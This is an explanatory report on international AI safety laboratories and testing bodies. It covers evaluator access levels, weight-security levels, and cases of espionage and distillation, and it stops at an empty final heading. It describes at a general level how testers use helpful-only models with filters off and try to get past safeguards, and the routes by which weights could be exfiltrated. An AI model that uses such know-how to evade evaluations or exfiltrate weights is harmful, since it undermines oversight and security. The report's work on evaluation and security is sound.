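# International AI safety laboratories and testing bodies: weight security, trade secrets and joint US–Chinese membership

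## What an international AI safety body needs from developers

An international AI safety body is an organisation through which several countries, or companies from several countries, would study or test the most capable AI systems on everyone's behalf. Governments, researchers and companies have proposed many such bodies since about 2018. Some would pool computing power for research, and others would examine new models before release. Little of this exists. The usual explanation is that developers will not let their models leave their control, that they fear for their trade secrets, and that no body has brought American and Chinese companies under one set of rules. A lack of money, legal mandate or political will might explain just as much, so the usual explanation needs to be checked against events. That requires knowing what such a body would ask of a company, and much of the answer concerns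 the very large computer file that holds a model's weights.

### Weights, and who holds them

A language model converts text into numbers, then multiplies and adds these with billions of stored numbers, called weights, in successive layers to calculate a score for every word or word fragment that could follow. During training, the developer runs this calculation over an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly so that the model predicts the text better. Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Open vs. Closed*, call weights the "statistical parameters that drive a model's core behavior". Anyone with a copy of the weights can run or alter the model without asking the developer.

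Compute means the chips and running time needed to train, run or test a model. According to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, ten thousand times as many as GPT-2 four years earlier. Few companies can afford the largest training runs. Those that do them, and so produce the most capable general-purpose models of their time, are called frontier developers. Belfield thinks international rules could concentrate on five to ten firms.

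Most of these firms keep their best models closed. The weights stay on servers the developer controls, and users send questions and receive answers through a service. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights. The developer of a closed model can filter inputs and outputs and cut off customers who break the terms of use. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists content filters and the enforcement of usage rules among the main protections that such developers rely on. Once the weights are public, these protections work only if whoever runs the copy chooses to keep them, and a user with some skill can train the safeguards away. Nobody can recall released weights, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out.

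That report also puts the lead of the best closed models over open-weight models at less than a year on prominent benchmarks, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts it at several months.

### What a test for dangerous abilities involves

Such a test is meant to establish, preferably before release, whether a model could give real help with something like a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Developers typically assess what the model can do first and then the safeguards around it, according to the *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association. Outsiders may take part in either stage.

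In the first stage, testers turn a feared harm into tasks they can score, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software. They run each task many times and compare the results with a level of ability that would count as dangerous. Getting the model's best performance is difficult because a commercial model will usually refuse a dangerous request, and testers cannot tell from a refusal whether the model has the ability. So they ask the developer to provide a "helpful-only" version, one without the training that produces refusals, and to switch off the filters. They may also ask for the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text that many models generate before an answer, which helps them tell a refusal from a failure. In the second stage, testers try to get past the restored safeguards.

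The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) holds that testers should judge an open-weight model mainly by what a well-resourced outsider could make it do through fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of chosen examples), and less by how the released version behaves.

An outside tester needs access to the model, information and time, which *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats as separate needs. The information can range from a yes or no to full internal test reports. When METR, a non-profit evaluator, tested an OpenAI model, OpenAI gave little more than a yes or no, confirming that METR's findings did not contradict its own. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but the outside testers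 of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. A team can run its existing tests in that time, but can seldom build new ones or repeat those that went wrong.

Access to the model itself comes in levels, which Charnock and colleagues sort roughly as follows.

| Level | What the outsider can reach | One thing it allows that the level below does not |
|---|---|---|
| No access before release | The public product, safeguards included | (lowest level) |
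| Black-box | Inputs and outputs of the unreleased model | Finding a dangerous ability before the public has the model |
| Grey-box | Also the probabilities behind each word, some internal activity, and fine-tuning on the tester's own examples | Reading off the probability of a rare answer |
| White-box | All internal activity, and retraining by a rule that the tester writes | Training the model towards a goal of the tester's choosing, to bring out hidden abilities |

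If a model produces a particular harmful sentence once in 10,000 tries, a black-box tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.905). A grey-box tester can feed in the sentence, read the probability that the model assigns to each successive word, and multiply these to get the probability of the whole sentence. This replaces thousands of queries with one, but works only for wording that the tester has thought of in advance.

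White-box methods let testers examine more of the model's internal calculations. Testers can record activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes a text, and look for patterns associated with lying, for example. They can also compute gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a given weight or input changed slightly, and use them to search for weaknesses far more efficiently than by guesswork.

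Researchers draw the borders between the levels slightly differently. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count a view of the chain of thought as grey-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count it as black-box. The ambiguity about white-box access matters more, because testers can examine a model closely without having a copy of it. A developer can offer much of what they want from white-box access through a special interface, or on its own premises, while the weights stay on its servers. But the term sounds as though the tester must have the weights, and Brundage and colleagues define it as full visibility into them.

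### Four kinds of body

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written by a group that included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, sorts proposed institutions by the job they would do: build expert consensus, set and monitor standards, spread access to AI, or conduct safety research. This section groups them slightly differently, into laboratories, testing bodies, inspectorates and forums, to make clearer what developers would have to supply. A real institution could combine several of these.

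The laboratory would probably be the most expensive body. Ho and colleagues model theirs on CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. Governments and others would provide chips and engineers, and leading researchers would work there on making AI reliable and harder to misuse. Chatham House, the London policy institute, examined the same idea as a "CERN for AI" and concluded that the body would need its own technical infrastructure, which could include data centres. Developers therefore need not supply the chips, but they would have to supply models, training data and design documents for the laboratory to study frontier AI.

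Whether an international safety body would need model weights depends on its research. Ho and colleagues think that scientists can design tests, and practise attacks on models, through an interface. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what calculation a model's weights perform, does need the weights, though perhaps not those of the newest and most sensitive models. Chatham House agrees about interpretability but thinks test design may also require the ability to copy a model. Both worry that safety researchers who leave a company for an international laboratory may lose touch with how developers build the systems. Ho and colleagues suggest dual appointments, which would make staff time one of a developer's larger contributions.

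A testing body has the narrower job of examining particular models and reporting what it finds. The national AI safety institutes, government-backed testers of advanced models, do this for their own governments (several have since dropped "safety" from their names). An international network has linked them since November 2024, as UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* recounts. A tester most needs an interface to the unreleased model, with the safeguards both on and off. It also needs documents that explain the model, and someone at the company who answers questions and fixes what breaks. It needs few chips of its own, because the model runs on the developer's machines.

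A testing body might also want the weights so that it can keep its test questions secret. If the questions end up in a model's training data, the model's later scores mean little. With an open-weight model, a tester can download the weights and run everything on its own computers. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) note in *Double Blind Evals* that a tester who uses a developer's ordinary interface sends that developer every question in plain text, and then has to trust a promise not to keep them.

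An inspectorate checks whether companies or countries obey rules they have accepted. The standard comparison is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Belfield proposes that national regulators require companies to give notice of very large training runs, describe their security, report on their data centres and share safety-test results, while an International AI Agency aligns and monitors the national systems. These requirements mostly involve paperwork, but later stages include visits to data centres and independent tests, for which he foresees structured access to the model "and perhaps the weights themselves".

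Unlike a tester, who can work with the model provided, an inspector has to confirm that the company has disclosed every relevant system and training run. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem, and no amount of access to one model solves it. The useful evidence lies in compute logs, training records, board minutes and interviews with employees, so an inspectorate may need more documents and staff time than any other body, but less access to the model.

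The body may also need a way to check whether developers' chips are in use. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the computation. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) goes further and describes hardware that certifies compliance by itself, with auditors stepping in when someone contests the result.

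Forums need very little from developers, who can contribute by sending someone to the meeting. One example is the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which held its first full session in Geneva in July 2026 and is due to hold its next in New York in May 2027, according to Fathom's *What makes a country ready to govern AI?* An expert commission modelled on the UN's climate panel needs somewhat more, because it needs research to assess. Ho and colleagues observe that one recent climate assessment drew on 14,000 scientific papers, and that in 2023 there was comparatively little research on the risks of advanced AI. A commission can work without model weights or a special interface, but it can learn about the newest models only from what their developers choose to publish.

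### The three obstacles and the weight-free design

Chatham House's list of hurdles for a "CERN for AI" includes weight security, trade secrets and joint US–Chinese membership, along with cost, delay and the fear that large technology companies would capture the institution.

Weight security is an obstacle because anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy and distribute them without the physical limits that apply to nuclear material, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes. Developers therefore guard their weights. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights in order to keep a test secret.

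Trade secrets are a separate concern, because an outsider without access to the weights can still learn a good deal from documents, staff and the model's answers. A competitor could even train its own model on those answers to copy some of the original model's abilities, a technique called distillation.

Joint US–Chinese membership is the political obstacle, because most leading developers are American or Chinese and the two governments treat each other as rivals in AI. They began talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that they still lack the official mechanisms to develop and carry out agreements.

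In a weight-free design, an outside body tests or studies models but never holds a closed model's weights. The term is descriptive and isn't the name of any single established proposal. The *AViD Workshop 2026*, a meeting of researchers on verifying AI development, describes the broader aim as trustworthy evidence about how developers train, test and deploy models, without unrestricted access to the weights.

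Several different arrangements fit the definition. Testers can work through an interface or at the developer's offices. A laboratory can test only open-weight models, and an inspectorate can inspect only records and chips. The developer and tester can also use a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment that lets approved code run on protected data or weights without exposing them. In the version that Trask and colleagues built, encrypted memory holds both the developer's weights and the tester's questions, and the tester receives only overall scores.

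Whether testing is weight-free depends on who can obtain a usable copy of the model, not on how deeply the model is examined. White-box study through a developer's interface is therefore weight-free. Testing is not weight-free if the laboratory receives a closed model's weights to keep on its own servers, even if the model is two years old and the laboratory only asks it questions.

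## Earlier attempts and where each one stopped

This section checks the usual explanation against several laboratories and shared-computing projects of the past few years. Most are European, and several have aims other than safety. The section does not assess the Multinational AGI Consortium proposed in 2023, the testing pledges made at that year's Bletchley summit, or the joint tests and budgets of the AI safety institutes, so its findings apply to laboratories but not to testing bodies.

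### Different plans under one name

"CERN for AI" became a common name for such laboratories, but supporters had different aims for them. According to Chatham House, the computer scientist Gary Marcus hoped a joint institution could take safety research beyond the capacity of any one company or country. Ian Hogarth, chair of the UK's AI Safety Institute, saw a way to do safer research in a controlled setting without a profit motive. Holger Hoos, a professor of AI, wanted a "beacon" that would attract talent from around the world.

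Chatham House warned that large scientific collaborations often run late and over budget. CERN's main accelerator took more than 10,000 scientists and engineers a decade to design and build. An AI laboratory might grow faster, because it can add chips in batches.

Getting information looked harder, because the laboratory would depend on companies for data, designs and engineering methods that they would want to keep secret. Aerospace companies have to share information to meet safety requirements, but AI developers had only made voluntary promises to open their models to selected researchers. Chatham House doubted that these promises would mean much without regulation. The problem may therefore be partly the lack of a legal requirement to share information, and not only trade secrecy.

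The hurdles Chatham House listed were all forecasts about a body that did not exist, so they cannot show why nobody had built one.

The International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN), which did start, has also drawn comparisons to CERN, although it has no central laboratory. Its founders include the Swiss foreign ministry, the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL, the Swiss and Finnish supercomputing centres, a European network of AI researchers and Data Science Africa. ETH Zurich (2024) announced that the first projects would begin that year and that the founders would finish setting up the network by 2025. *ICAIN*, a page by the Finnish centre, CSC, confirms that pilot projects to advance the United Nations' development goals began in 2024, including one on weather prediction. A later partnership with AI Singapore uses a Swiss-made language model to develop AI for Southeast Asia, according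 to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

The Swiss government still presents ICAIN as a working network in About Switzerland's *How Switzerland became a global hub for artificial intelligence*, though it is unclear whether the founders finished the formal set-up on time. Its projects apply AI to public problems and don't seem to require a frontier developer's weights. ICAIN's survival therefore shows that countries can share supercomputers, but it is little evidence of whether they could study closed models together.

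### What a European laboratory would cost

In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, seeking a second term as president of the European Commission, promised a European AI research council that would pool resources as CERN does. The same year, a Brussels think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations published the most detailed costing of such a laboratory, *CERN for AI* by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues. It put the price at €30–35 billion over three years, with an itemised estimate of €31.5 billion.

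| Item | Main assumption | Cost over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 200,000 Nvidia GB200 units at about €65,000 each | €13 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | 470 megawatts of computing equipment at €14 million per megawatt | €6.5 billion |
| Connections between chips | A percentage added to the price of the chips | €5 billion |
| Staff | 3,000 people at an average of €500,000 a year | €4.5 billion |
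| Energy | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour | €1.5 billion |
| Other operations | Maintenance and governance | €1 billion |

The energy figure looks high, since the stated price, load and efficiency give about €0.9 billion, but the difference is small compared with the total. Most of the money goes to computing equipment and the buildings that house it.

Juijn and colleagues give several reasons for wanting so much compute. Larger models trained on more data tend to perform better. Researchers had been leaving universities for companies, partly because companies could offer them more chips. The laboratory would also run three to ten research programmes at once, in the hope that one would find a way to make AI trustworthy. The authors regard this as an unsolved scientific problem on which any single approach may well fail.

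Juijn and colleagues also insist on putting the chips in no more than five places, because chips constantly exchange data during a large training run and long distances between them slow the work. The limit is awkward for a European institution, because every member state would like a share of the investment. They think political compromises of this sort weakened earlier European programmes. In one, sixteen countries shared a budget of less than €100 million to train language models in their own languages.

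The other weakness they identify is too little total funding. The Commission had announced €800 million for new AI infrastructure over three years, while Microsoft was spending $19 billion a quarter on capital investment. The EU's eight shared supercomputers had about 32,000 AI chips in total, most of an older generation. Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of 2024.

The European laboratory would train its own models, so it would not have to ask OpenAI or anyone else for theirs. But it would have to protect its own weights from theft. *Building CERN for AI*, the Centre for Future Generations' follow-up report of early 2025, therefore includes them among the assets that need strong security.

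The laboratory's first members would be countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, along with trusted partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada, so the plan did not depend on bringing the United States and China together. The follow-up report identified a legal basis in Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to set up joint undertakings for research. A legal analysis that the think tank commissioned found this a natural fit. The laboratory could operate without anyone else's weights, but it still required more than €30 billion in funding.

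### What the Commission launched

The Commission followed up on von der Leyen's promise by launching the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE) in Copenhagen in November 2025. Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception* (2025) reported that the core of RAISE is €107 million in research grants. That is about one three-hundredth of the think tank's estimate. RAISE links existing institutions and has no building of its own. Much of the money pays for applying AI to science, in areas such as materials, climate and laboratory automation.

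Comparing the budgets is a little unfair, because RAISE is a different kind of project. But the Commission presented it as the way to deliver a CERN for AI, and people at the launch judged it on those terms. Nathan Benaich, an investor who co-writes an annual survey of the AI industry, told Science|Business that EU investments in AI were "perpetually 10-100 times too small". He also told the audience that European policymakers were mainly trying to keep their jobs. The heads of two university associations supported the plan but asked for more money, and one also asked for it to arrive on time.

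Other people also worried about the timing. Most of the grants fall under the EU's research programme for 2026–27, so projects might not start until 2028 or 2029. A researcher at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory complained that projects then running under that programme had fixed their plans before ChatGPT existed and had little freedom to change them.

When the Commission published the strategy behind RAISE in October 2025, Max Reddel, who co-wrote the €31.5 billion estimate, argued in Centre for Future Generations' *the RAISE trilemma* that its design tried to do too many things at once. In his view, Europe could help academics get compute, fund ambitious projects through an agency, or build a frontier laboratory with its own staff, but it had not chosen. RAISE was still in its pilot phase in June 2026, when the Commission was looking for scientists to advise it, according to ERA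 Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026).

Larger sums are going to "gigafactories", very large data centres that companies, universities and public bodies would share. *7 siêu nhà máy AI trị giá hơn 30 tỷ euro*, a summary of European press reports in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, describes a plan for up to seven sites, with as much as €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from private investors. The Commission intends to supply about €5 billion, but its current budget lets it commit only about €1 billion. The rest depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which member states are still negotiating, so the Commission has had to split the programme into two stages. This funding gap is the clearest case in the record of a specific obstacle delaying a specific project.

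Even if all seven gigafactories opened, they would provide compute, not a safety laboratory. Their private operators must show that they can support themselves by selling services. In return for their investment, the EU and the participating countries would receive a share of the computing time, which they could give to a public research laboratory if they set one up.

### A laboratory for mid-sized countries

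*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) calls on such countries to go further and build frontier models together. It is addressed to "bridge powers", its term for mid-sized economies that have useful AI resources but cannot match the United States or China on their own. Its authors include Hoos and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research. The group is associated with Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, the Quebec institute Mila and other organisations.

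Their economic argument is that training a model is worth sharing because it costs the same however many countries use the result. The cost of running a model rises with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own use. They expect the hardware and training bill for a leading model to grow from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the price of the largest computing cluster from $3 billion to over $20 billion.

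They think bridge powers could raise enough compute and talent between them. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The blueprint's compute figures are less encouraging. Measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, the United States has 1,079,000, China has 231,000 and the other G7 countries have 79,000 together. The authors reply that DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France came close to the frontier while spending less, and that bridge powers could make similar choices. They also counted on five European gigafactories by 2027, but Tiền Phong reports that the first is scheduled to open in mid-2028.

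Abecassis and colleagues accept that downloading an open-weight model would be enough for many commercial purposes. But some licences restrict military use, and the authors expect governments to press developers to stop releasing weights as open-weight models become more dangerous. Countries that relied on those releases would then fall further behind. The authors therefore treat other countries' protection of weights as a reason to build a laboratory rather than an obstacle to building one.

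The blueprint deliberately excludes the United States and China because it is meant to make other countries less dependent on them. It is also a memo by researchers, who concede that keeping up with the frontier would probably take significantly more investment than governments have planned.

A year later, seven European governments announced a similar but smaller project. *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), a French presidential press release of 2 December, names Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland as the initiators of the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research laboratory supported by the European Commission. The first phase is to have more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD and the German company Schwarz Digits, have promised €800 million over five years. The governments plan to add 100 million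 hours of chip time a year from public computers.

That equals about 11,400 chips running day and night for a year (100 million ÷ 8,760 hours). The Centre for Future Generations wanted 200,000 GB200 units with two chips each, or 400,000 chips, about 35 times as many. The ratio is rough because the types of chip may differ.

Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that the private contributions to the €1 billion include computing time and engineering help as well as money, and that the announcement does not break them down. The announcement also does not specify which countries will provide the computing time or on which machines. Juijn and colleagues argued that large experiments need many chips in one place, so computing time scattered across seven countries would be much less useful.

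The laboratory's early plans include models of the physical world, new learning methods, simulation and tools for scientific research. Its founders emphasise European talent, start-ups and technological independence, so it resembles a CERN for AI more than an international safety laboratory. They describe it as open, but Libnanews notes that they have not yet decided on the licences for its results, models or model weights. It is expected to begin work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, so it is too early to say where it will stop.

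### One laboratory for both rivals

The European plans avoid the problem of American and Chinese membership. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) makes membership of both countries central to its proposal. Goldstein, a philosopher in Hong Kong, and Salib, a law professor in Houston, worry that a race for military AI could tempt the losing country to attack before the other finishes.

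One earlier proposal was for the country in front to share its best model with the other. Because models are so easy to copy, this was meant to let the other country catch up at once, so that neither gained a decisive advantage. But neither side could trust a promise to share, because a country might hand over a weaker model and keep a better one secret.

Goldstein and Salib therefore propose merging a leading American developer with a leading Chinese one. They use OpenAI and DeepSeek as their example and call the merged laboratory "OpenSeek". Both governments would put their AI investment into it, so that it remained the best laboratory in the world and neither had reason to fear a better model elsewhere. It would train one base model and adapt it separately for each country. The two countries would also divide the compute for running AI systems roughly equally, since a copy of the model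 is of little use to a country without the chips to run it.

In OpenSeek, the exchange of ideas between Americans and Chinese would be a benefit, because each government would know that the other had the same technology. Companies, by contrast, try to stop their employees from passing ideas to competitors.

The plan may not solve the problem of trust, because a government could join OpenSeek and still put its best people and chips into a secret project. The joint laboratory would stay ahead only if both governments committed most of their resources to it, and each would first want to be sure that the other would do the same. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that coordination would be difficult even if both countries decided that racing was foolish. They name no government or company that supports the idea, so the proposal gives no evidence of where a real negotiation would break down.

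### Which causes have evidence behind them

Lack of money is the best-supported explanation. It delayed the gigafactories, and both supporters and critics of RAISE complained about the size of its budget. Political will is harder to assess separately, because governments show how much they want something partly by what they pay for it. Juijn and colleagues give a more specific political reason, that member states spread investment among themselves when the work needed it concentrated in a few places.

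There is no documented case here of a laboratory failing because a developer refused to share weights or trade secrets, and none failed because its American and Chinese members could not agree. The usual explanation is therefore unproven, though it may still be right. The European laboratories planned to train their own models, so they never had to ask a frontier developer for a closed one. Their designers may have chosen that route partly because they expected a refusal. An international laboratory that asked for closed models might meet the resistance that Chatham House predicted, but none of these projects got far enough to test this.

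In the table, "reported" means someone says the factor caused a delay or shortfall that has already happened. "Expected" means someone predicts it will be an obstacle, and a dash means neither.

| Attempt | Present state | Weight security | Trade secrets | US–Chinese membership | Money | Mandate | Political will |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global "CERN for AI" | Proposal | Expected | Expected | Expected | Expected | Expected | – |
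| ICAIN | Active | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Centre for Future Generations' laboratory | Proposal | – | – | – | Expected | – | Expected |
| RAISE | In pilot phase in June 2026 | – | – | – | Reported | – | Reported |
| EU gigafactories | Choosing sites | – | – | – | Reported | – | – |
| Blueprint for bridge powers | Proposal | – | – | – | Expected | – | – |
| OpenSeek | Proposal | – | – | Expected | – | – | – |
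| EFAI | Due to start in 2027 | – | – | – | – | – | – |

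## Weight security: why developers will not hand over their models

None of the laboratories described so far asked a frontier developer for the weights of a closed model, so there is no refusal on record. A developer would have good reason to refuse, because it would have to trust someone else to guard the weights and could never get them back if they leaked. The strength of that reason depends partly on how well the developer itself guards them.

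### What a thief gets

The standard work on the subject, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by the American research organisation RAND, calls weights the "crown jewels" of an AI company. Weights are the product of training, which takes a great deal of money, data and engineering skill. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights gets the model without that expense or work. The thief still needs chips to run it, but RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent for about 750 words. Knowing the model's architecture, meaning the way its layers fit together, also helps, but an engineer can memorise that and a thief may be able to work it out from the weights.

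The copy can do everything the original can. The developer can no longer enforce safeguards on it, recall it or correct flaws discovered later, as with a released open-weight model.

RAND counts one clear leak of a top model and arguably a second, citing press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Meta had been sending its model to approved researchers when a copy appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Both leaks followed a decision to give copies to outsiders, and neither seems to have involved a break-in. An international laboratory would also be asking developers to give copies to outsiders.

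Developers' other secrets, such as their training methods, are harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that such know-how is scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Weights sit in one very large file, and its size makes them easier to defend.

### Limits on outgoing data

A model with 1.05 trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up about 1.05 terabytes, or 1,050 gigabytes. A connection that carries 10 gigabits a second moves 1.25 gigabytes a second, so a thief with full use of it could copy the whole file in 840 seconds, or 14 minutes. If the building's connection let out only one gigabyte a day, the same theft would take 1,050 days, or almost three years. By then somebody would probably have noticed, and the model would be badly out of date.

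An outflow limit works because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. A 500-word answer takes up about 3,000 bytes, so a gigabyte holds roughly 330,000 of them. A team of testers could work comfortably under a limit of one gigabyte a day, but a public chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could not. If the limit were raised to 100 gigabytes a day to accommodate the chatbot, a thief could copy the weights out in ten and a half days.

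The experts whom RAND consulted argued heatedly about outflow limits. Some thought them extremely useful and barely noticeable to legitimate users, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. They may have disagreed partly because they had different users in mind. An international testing body could easily work under such limits, since it mostly needs answers and scores. An interpretability laboratory would find it harder, because recordings of a model's internal activity take up far more space than its answers.

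The limit must also be hard to switch off. An intruder who takes control of a computer can change a limit set in software, so RAND recommends enforcing it in hardware at the higher levels of security. *Security Architecture*, part of a newer draft standard, applies a physical limit at the boundary of the sealed zone that holds the weights, so that the limit still works if the other defences fail. Larger transfers between zones must travel on encrypted physical media.

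An outflow limit works only if it covers every connection, and it does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a storage device. It also does not stop distillation, which needs only the model's answers.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories ranging from software flaws to bribery. With the help of just over 30 experts, it judged which attackers could use each method and what a defender would need. From this it defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each of which includes everything in the levels before it.

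| Level | Whom it should stop | One thing it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort or attacking no one in particular | Weights kept only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
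| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Outflow limits enforced in hardware |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation from outside networks, except for models in commercial use |

The top two security levels, SL4 and SL5, differ in how much effort the attacker puts into each operation. SL4 should stop operations that the leading states can mount more than a hundred times a year, while SL5 should stop those they reserve for a handful of targets and tailor to each one. RAND therefore asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

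RAND's experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but increasingly disagreed about the higher ones. Some believed that SL3 would keep out everybody, while others believed that no system would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The upper levels are therefore informed judgements that nobody has tested against the attackers they describe. RAND cautiously defines SL5 as covering a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by leading states. In 2024 it considered SL5 out of reach and expected that developers would need help from national security agencies to achieve it.

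*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is an attempt to make the top security level achievable by 2028 or 2029. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the project behind the standard works with more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, national security leaders and data-centre operators. The standard's first version contains 43 controls and concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, because a company that starts on these late cannot catch up quickly.

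*Open Questions*, the draft's list of unsettled points, includes whether chips that meet the requirements will be available in time and whether weights need a separate rack, room or building. The draft also leaves open whether some of the checks on what the chips are running are practical for interpretability research, which is the main reason a safety laboratory would want weights.

### Where developers stand

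In September 2024 Belfield wrote that no company had reached SL3. Developers disclose so little that it is hard to be precise about what has happened since. A co-leader of the SL5 project said this in *Security*, a May 2025 talk, and added that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops. A company that allows this does not meet SL2.

*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a 2025 post on the AI Lab Watch blog, is the most useful outside comparison of what four developers claimed and what seemed believable. The developers had recently conceded that their best models might help extremists make biological weapons, so their safety claims now depended partly on keeping the weights away from such people.

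| Developer | Its claim in 2025 | The post's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Strong protection against most attackers, including organised crime and corporate spies | Adequate if true, but the exception for many insiders is dubious |
| Google DeepMind | SL2 | Credible, but too low for its current models |
| OpenAI | Risks "sufficiently minimized", with no attackers named | Probably slightly above SL2 |
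| xAI | Enough protection against a motivated attacker who is not a state | Very implausible |

One blogger made these judgements from public documents, and the companies may have improved since. But none of the four claimed to be safe from a determined state.

Anthropic's policy, as *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* quotes it, promises protection against state-sponsored programmes only when they use broad, untargeted methods, and excludes sophisticated insiders and insiders whom a state has compromised. The post argues that Anthropic probably misses even this limited standard, because the corporate spies it promises to stop would include any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which supply it with computing power. Anthropic maintains that it has the protections in place, and in May 2025 it listed some of them, including limits on data outflow and a rule that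 two people must authorise sensitive actions.

Anthropic has published more about its plans than its competitors have. As Zvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's 2026 policy recommends SL4 for the whole industry, along with protection against insiders, including the chief executive. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own.

The company's position on isolated networks, which SL5 requires, has also changed. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that in May 2026 the company doubted they were feasible within one or two years. In October Anthropic (2026) announced that it had built a prototype and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It used the prototype mostly to measure how much the restrictions would slow down work, and did not focus on the physical security that a real version would need. Anthropic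 aims to complete most of a broader list of security improvements by July 2027. It still hopes to be "highly protected against most attackers", which is roughly what it claimed in 2025, and does not promise any particular level of protection against future attackers.

### Whether China already has American weights

If developers cannot keep out a determined state, one may already have stolen their weights. Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, said after the US elections of November 2026 that it seemed "entirely possible" that the Chinese government can and does steal weights from American companies. He suggested it might therefore have fuller access to frontier models than the US government. He gave no evidence for this.

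American officials have also warned about distillation, which can cost a company a good deal but does not give anyone its weights. In April 2026, TechRadar's *'We will be taking action to protect American innovation'* reported a White House memo that accused foreign entities, mostly based in China, of distilling American models in "industrial-scale campaigns". *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026) reported that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cyber-defence agency CISA issued their own warning about distillation in September.

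In July 2026, former officials gave the House Intelligence Committee a broader warning that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). The warning supports the claim that China is trying to steal technology, but does not identify a stolen model.

Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, committed the best-documented theft from a frontier developer. The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon* describes the indictment, which accused him of copying more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account in 2022 and 2023 while secretly working for two Chinese companies. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The files were not model weights but descriptions of Google's chips and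 the software that joins them into supercomputers.

There is a proven case of espionage against an American AI company, and officials have alleged large-scale distillation, but none of these cases shows that China has stolen a frontier model's weights. The lack of a public case is not very reassuring, because many of RAND's national security experts said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public, and skilled intruders often go undetected for years. Wiblin's claim that such theft is "entirely possible" is fair, but his suggestion that it is already happening is unproven.

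### What an international host adds

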